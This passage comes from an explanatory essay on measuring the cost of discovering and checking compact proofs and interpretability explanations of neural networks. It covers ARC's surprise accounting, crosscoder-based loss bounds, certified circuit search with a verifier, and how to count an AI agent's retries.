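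These scores don't reflect how much work each discovery takes. Anyone can see that the final gate is an OR, and noticing this lowers the total by almost 149 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes longer to spot and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although the last step depends on it. Someone who sees the whole pattern in a minute and someone who needs a week both get a total of 23 bits, which doesn't count any patterns they tried and abandoned.

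De Morgan's laws add no bits to an explanation because they hold for every circuit. ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the same rule to a trained network with ten weights. The network identifies the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, four for comparing coefficients, and about 22 for two pairs of coefficients that agree to one part in 2^11. Rescaling the network and deriving the general form of its output add no bits, because neither step depends on the values of the weights.

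By this rule, the lemmas about softmax in the Max-of-4 proofs would also count for zero bits, since the validity argument holds for any weights, even though proving them may have been some of the hardest work in the project. Choosing one of the 100 strategies because it works best on a particular network would add about 6.6 bits, whether a program tried all 100 overnight or a researcher spent a year arriving at one.

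ARC compares an explanation's total bits of surprise with the bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, not with the researchers' work. The explanation amounts to full understanding if its total is no higher than that amount. For the network with ten weights, 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. ARC has put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights but has not fully understood it. That effort adds no bits to any score, because there is no complete explanation to score.

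The method is also still informal. In the LessWrong discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, someone working on heuristic explanations calls much of the accounting "somewhat ambiguous or informal". ARC has since turned to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that some method of estimating from a network's structure can do at least as well as sampling with the same computation, if it receives "suitable advice". The comparison doesn't count the work of finding that advice.

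### What a proof still checks by enumeration

Unexplained dimensionality, the number of values a proof has to enumerate, is easier to calculate for a real network. For each black box in a proof, Gross and colleagues take the logarithm of the number of functions it could be. In practice, this means counting the values someone would have to look up, so a table with two numbers for each of 64 inputs counts as 128.

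Brute force leaves 2^30 values in a single black box. The cubic checker instead uses five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries each, and the two that depend on position have 64 × 4 each. The total is 12,800 entries, which matches the published figure of 2^14 when rounded to the nearest power of two.

Unexplained dimensionality would agree with surprise accounting for brute force on ARC's circuit, because 256 unexplained true-or-false outputs amount to 256 bits. The methods differ for trained networks, where each unexplained value is a real number. Unexplained dimensionality counts each value as one, however much precision the proof requires, whereas ARC counted about 11 bits for each close agreement between coefficients. Unexplained dimensionality also leaves out how far the bound falls below the true accuracy, a gap that would add to the total in surprise accounting.

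The cubic proof has 12,800 unexplained values, more than the network's 8,320 weights. Dimensions and bits aren't directly comparable, but this suggests that the proof falls well short of full understanding by ARC's standard, as we might expect from a proof that rests on a single insight.

Unexplained dimensionality also can't replace a record of hours, because the team had to find the same insight only once, yet the reduction it gives depends on the input length. On four numbers, the cubic proof reduces the number of unexplained values by a factor of 2^16. On twenty numbers, brute force leaves 2^126 values unexplained and the cubic proof still leaves only about 2^14, so the factor is about 2^112.

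## What changes when machines find the proofs?

When a program searches for a proof, we can measure the search in the same computational units as the checking. Nobody has to convert person-years into FLOPs or remember which ideas failed, because failed runs use processor time just as successful ones do. How far automation solves the measurement problem depends on how much of the discovery the program does. Automation was also one of the reasons for developing compact proofs. In the slides for Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a talk about the project, the team asks whether people could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for finding explanations if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow.

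### From a crosscoder to a proof

A transformer passes information from layer to layer in a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent them as a combination of a few active "features" from a large set, and then to recover the original numbers from those features. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that handles the residual streams of all the layers at once, so a single set of features describes the whole network's activity.

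Gross told Filan that a trained crosscoder gets "really close to a proof, basically fully automatically". The proof would give an upper bound on the network's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, over a fixed dataset such as a collection of stories. The proof has to include an encoding of the dataset that lists which features are active on each token (a word or piece of a word) and how strongly.

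The checker begins by taking the features at face value. It decodes them into the last layer's numbers, turns these into predictions and computes the loss, without running the layers in between. Then it decodes the features into the first layer's numbers and measures how far these are from the real input. What remains is to bound how much the error can grow on its way through the network. The paper that came out of the project, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), does this one layer at a time with the inequality

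ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + τ_l.

Here ε_l is a bound on the gap at layer l between the network's actual values and the decoded ones. K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a gap, and τ_l is the new error that arises when the layer acts on the features in a way the crosscoder doesn't predict.

If the checker calculated τ_l separately for every token, it would run the network on the whole dataset again. To avoid this, the proof relies on features having little effect on one another. The checker sends each feature through the network alone, adds up the results and allows for interactions. At each neuron, it treats the strongest feature as the signal and the others as interference. Bounding the interference for every pair of n features takes about n² forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one token.

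Checking pairs is a compromise between a tight bound and a short proof. Gross explained to Filan that checking triples would give a tighter bound but a longer proof. Leaving out the pairs would shorten the proof, but if 100 features were active at once, each would have 99 error terms, and the checker would have to treat every feature as if it were the strongest.

The length of the whole proof is roughly

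T·c + n²·F,

where T is the number of tokens in the dataset, F is the cost of a forward pass and c is the cost of decoding the first and last layers for one token. Brute force on the same dataset costs T·F. The computation for training the crosscoder and encoding the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, because the count covers only checking.

The project's main crosscoder has 1,536 features, so n² is about 2.4 million. Its training data contains 2.1 million stories. If we assume 200 tokens per story, T is 420 million, and brute force takes almost 180 times as many forward passes as checking the pairs. With more than about 20,500 features, n² would exceed T, and checking the pairs would take more passes than brute force.

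The T·c term is harder to reduce. Gross compared it to running the dataset through a two-layer model. The project's language model has only four layers, so by that comparison the proof would save at most about half of the computation. With a hundred-layer model, it could save more. Gross hadn't worked out the figures before the interview and conceded that a crosscoder might save nothing over brute force.

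### Encoding the data takes a brute-force run

To see which features are active on a token, someone has to run the network on it and record the activity at every layer. Encoding the whole dataset therefore requires a complete brute-force run, which already gives the exact loss. For anyone who only wants a guarantee for that dataset, this is a better result than the proof can provide, and they could stop there.

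Every network needs its own encoding, so in the break-even condition the encoding is part of the adaptation cost A. A is then at least as large as B, the cost of brute force, so no number of networks is enough to break even. The cubic proof for Max-of-4 does much better because its A is close to zero.

The proof could still save computation if many people wanted to check the same result for themselves. Suppose that training the crosscoder and encoding the data take 1.5 times as much computation as brute force, and that checking takes half as much. The proof then reduces the total once more than three people check it. (A succinct cryptographic proof would save them far more, provided they accept its assumptions.)

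There may be ways to encode the data that take less compute. Gross mentioned a version that works from a sample, which would make the guarantee probabilistic. Someone could also guess the features with a smaller program instead of running the network. A wrong guess would loosen the bound but couldn't make the theorem false, because the checker measures the resulting error.

### What the crosscoder project reported

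The project was about four weeks old when Gross described it to Filan. The group began by replicating an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on how a network's features change during further training. *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) reports the replication, which used TinyStories-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories.

*Interactions between crosscoder features*, the paper on proofs, followed in June 2026. It shows how to build a proof in principle, but its bounds for a full model are vacuous, meaning that they don't usefully limit the loss. Gross had expected this unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. The inequality above shows how bounds can become vacuous. If each layer could stretch a gap tenfold, four layers would multiply the initial error by 10,000.

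The researchers got informative bounds for individual layers of neurons. They have only an initial breakdown of the error for attention, and have not yet analysed the steps that rescale the numbers between layers.

Their more practical result is a way to reduce the interference. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for an average of 30 per cent of the combined size of all the features' contributions. When the researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features' contributions, this share rose to 60 per cent with essentially no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80 per cent with about 20 per cent more error. In tests on one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the crosscoder's full performance with a moderate penalty, and 10 per cent without one.

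This should help future proofs, because the checker would have to allow for less interference. But the penalty that brings the share to 80 per cent also halves how much of the model's performance the full crosscoder preserves in that layer. A proof needs a crosscoder that describes the network accurately and features that interact little, but these aims start to conflict.

Each training run took less than three hours on an A40, an older and slower Nvidia chip than the H100. Even at the H100 price of $3.39 an hour, a run would cost about $10, compared with the $400,000 assumed earlier for two person-years of research. The $10 covers only one run, though. The team tried a range of penalties and repeated the training with other models and larger crosscoders. GPT-4o, a much larger language model, wrote descriptions of the features and tested whether they fitted, which also cost something. (The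 proof doesn't depend on those descriptions, because the checker works with the features' numbers.)

People still had to devise the inequality, decide to treat the strongest feature as the signal and work out how to measure the rest. With a crosscoder, they would need to do most of this only once. Researchers wrote the earlier compact proofs by hand for each task, but a general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would apply to any network that has a crosscoder. In the break-even condition, most of the human work would go into D, the one-off cost of discovery, and most of the machine work into A. We don't yet know how much more human work it would take to get useful bounds, and the researchers expect better bounds to make the proofs longer.

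### Finding circuits with a verifier

A more complete example of automated discovery is the work of Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their software looks for circuits, which are parts of a network that behave like the whole network when the remaining parts are fixed at constant values. Most methods test a circuit only on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues want a guarantee for every input in a small region around given images:

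|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

For image classification, f_G(z) is the network's score for the correct class, f_C(z) is the circuit's score for that class, and δ is a tolerance the user chooses.

The search starts with the whole network and tries removing its components one at a time. After each removal, a verifier called α,β-CROWN checks whether the inequality still holds throughout the region. If it holds, the component stays out, and otherwise the program puts it back. A verifier normally checks one network, so the researchers join the full network and the circuit into a single network with a shared input.

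This procedure can keep components that the circuit doesn't need. Suppose two components cancel each other out, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both leaves it working. A search that removes one component at a time will keep both. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter guarantee avoids this problem. If the circuit must also work for a wide enough range of values in the rest of the network, and a technical condition on those values holds, the search always ends with a circuit that contains no smaller valid one. A smaller circuit made of different components could still exist.

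The table gives averages for one circuit, with the basic guarantee. The last column shows how many of the circuits found by sampling satisfied the inequality throughout the region.

| Images | Components in the network | Components in the certified circuit | Time to find it | Time with sampling | Sampled circuits that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 19.2 | 2,971 s | 0.23 s | 46.5% |
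| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 29.6 | 991 s | 0.11 s | 27.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 15.8 | 612 s | 0.31 s | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet (airport runways) | 8 | 6.8 | 180 s | 0.01 s | 9.5% |

The certified search took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling. For CIFAR-10, certifying circuits against changes in the rest of the network took even longer, about 90 minutes per circuit. The researchers used one L40S graphics card for most experiments and only an ordinary processor for TaxiNet. At the H100 price, the 2,971 seconds for a CIFAR-10 circuit would cost about $2.80.

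This is close to ideal for measuring the cost of discovery, because the search is a series of checks and the recorded time includes the ones that fail. Going through all 72 components of the CIFAR-10 network takes 72 queries to the verifier, while certifying the finished circuit takes one. If the queries take similar times, finding the circuit takes about 72 times as long as checking it.

That ratio depends on how small the circuit has to be. A binary search needs only six or seven queries for 72 components, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one necessary component. The program could need thousands of queries if it goes through the components repeatedly until it can't remove any single one. To look for the smallest possible circuit in the MNIST network, the researchers test the effect of removing sets of up to three neurons, of which there are 4,991. The computation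 needed for discovery is therefore easy to measure, but it has no single value, even for one network.

The guarantees are also narrow. Each circuit covers small changes to three images, or to one in the experiments on finding the smallest circuits. The 100 circuits for CIFAR-10 took about 83 hours of machine time and together cover small changes to 300 images. Covering larger changes is harder. When the researchers allowed changes up to five times as large on MNIST, the search took 1,700 seconds and kept about 29 of the 31 neurons, so the circuit was almost the whole network and explained very little.

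Such a guarantee shows only that the circuit agrees with the network, even where the network is wrong, whereas a compact proof shows that the network is accurate. The recorded time leaves out the years spent building the verifier and the researchers' work in choosing the region, tolerance and components.

### Counting an AI agent's attempts

With both programs, people chose the form of the explanation in advance, and the software filled it in. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a proof assistant, might also come up with ideas like the doubled angles in modular addition. Its computing cost is easy to measure because companies usually charge by the token. But an agent may fail many times before it succeeds, so the cost of a proof depends on which attempts we count.

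Suppose an agent tries a list of unsolved mathematical problems with a budget of $1,000 for each and solves two. When people let it keep trying, it solves three more, and all the attempts together cost $200,000, or $40,000 per solution. The fixed-budget result is more useful to someone deciding whether to spend $1,000 on a similar problem, while the full total gives a better idea of what the agent can do and at what cost. A report that listed all five solutions but counted only the cost of the successful runs would greatly understate the cost of finding them.

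The same problem would arise with compact proofs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, finding a proof costs c/p on average. If an attempt costs $200 and one in twenty succeeds, the expected cost is $4,000, and there is a 36 per cent chance that the first twenty attempts all fail. Someone who reports only the successful run will give the cost as $200. Retries don't make a proof any less valid, so we can't tell from the proof how many there were.

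At $4,000, including all the retries, machine discovery would cost a hundredth of the $400,000 assumed for human discovery. For one Max-of-K network, the lower cost would reduce the break-even length only from 8.7 numbers to 7.7. It would make more difference where the comparison depends on the number of networks. For the group-operation networks that Wu and colleagues studied, the number needed to recover the cost of discovery would fall from about 1.8 billion to 18 million.

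### Should discovery cost no more than training?

Another way to judge the computation needed for discovery is to compare it with the computation used to train the network. ARC leans towards this approach. It hopes that finding the advice assumed in its conjecture about sampling won't take much more computation than training did, perhaps because a program can learn the explanation alongside the network.

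Anyone who could afford to train the network could probably afford a search of about the same size for an explanation of it. Training is also a search, and it found the algorithm that the explanation has to describe. But a search of that size might not find the explanation, since some networks may have short explanations that are extremely hard to extract.

Crosscoders do better under this standard than in the comparison with brute force. Training runs a network forward on each example and then works backward to adjust the weights, which together take about three times as much computation as the forward run alone. Encoding the training data requires only the forward run, so it takes about a third of the computation of one pass of training. The encoding would therefore fit easily within a compute limit tied to training, even though it rules out the proof as a substitute for brute force on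 the same data.

For Max-of-4, such a budget would be tiny. Training each network on 384,000 sequences took about as much computation as 1.15 million forward runs, or 7 per cent of the brute-force computation. Brute force takes about a minute and a half, so discovery would have to fit into roughly six seconds of machine time per network, or about a quarter of an hour for all 151, far less time than the team spent on its research.

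The certified circuits probably exceed the limit too. The MNIST network has only 10,479 weights and should train within a minute or two on modern hardware, but finding a circuit for three images takes about ten minutes.

A budget tied to training also grows when training is wasteful. If one team uses ten times as much computation as another to train an equally good network, it can use ten times as much on discovery and still meet the standard, even though neither the explanation nor the work of finding it is any better.

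### Costs that the computing bill leaves out

An agent that finds a proof was expensive to train. The test suggested earlier for researchers' education, which counts only what would not have happened without the project, works reasonably well here. Under that test, the cost includes training a crosscoder for one particular network and any extra training that prepares a model to find compact proofs, but not training a general-purpose model that a company would have built anyway. The price of a general-purpose model's tokens probably covers part of its training, but outsiders can't easily tell how much.

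Even when agents search for the proof, someone has to choose the network, state the theorem, set up the tools and stop runs that aren't making progress. The token bill doesn't include these hours, so the team still needs a time log.

People may also have to review the result. If an agent writes the validity argument in a proof assistant, software can check every step, and people only have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted proved. If it writes an ordinary mathematical argument, an expert has to read it, and a long chain of unfamiliar lemmas could take days.

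Gross suggested to Filan that a compact enough proof would make the exact theorem less important. The theorem might establish only that a second AI model classifies a network's outputs as safe, which is a weak standard. But people could learn from the proof why the outputs look safe and whether they are. To learn this, someone would have to read the proof or build a program that translates it into terms people understand. The reading time counts toward the cost of using the proof this way, even if machines do all the finding and checking.

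How much review matters depends on how often people have to do it. A few days spent reading one validity argument might cover millions of networks. Reviewing each network separately would be far more expensive. At $200,000 a year, a minute of someone's time costs about $1.70. Checking a proof instead of running brute force saved about two hundredths of a cent per group-operation network. A one-minute review of each network would therefore cost several thousand times what the proof saves.
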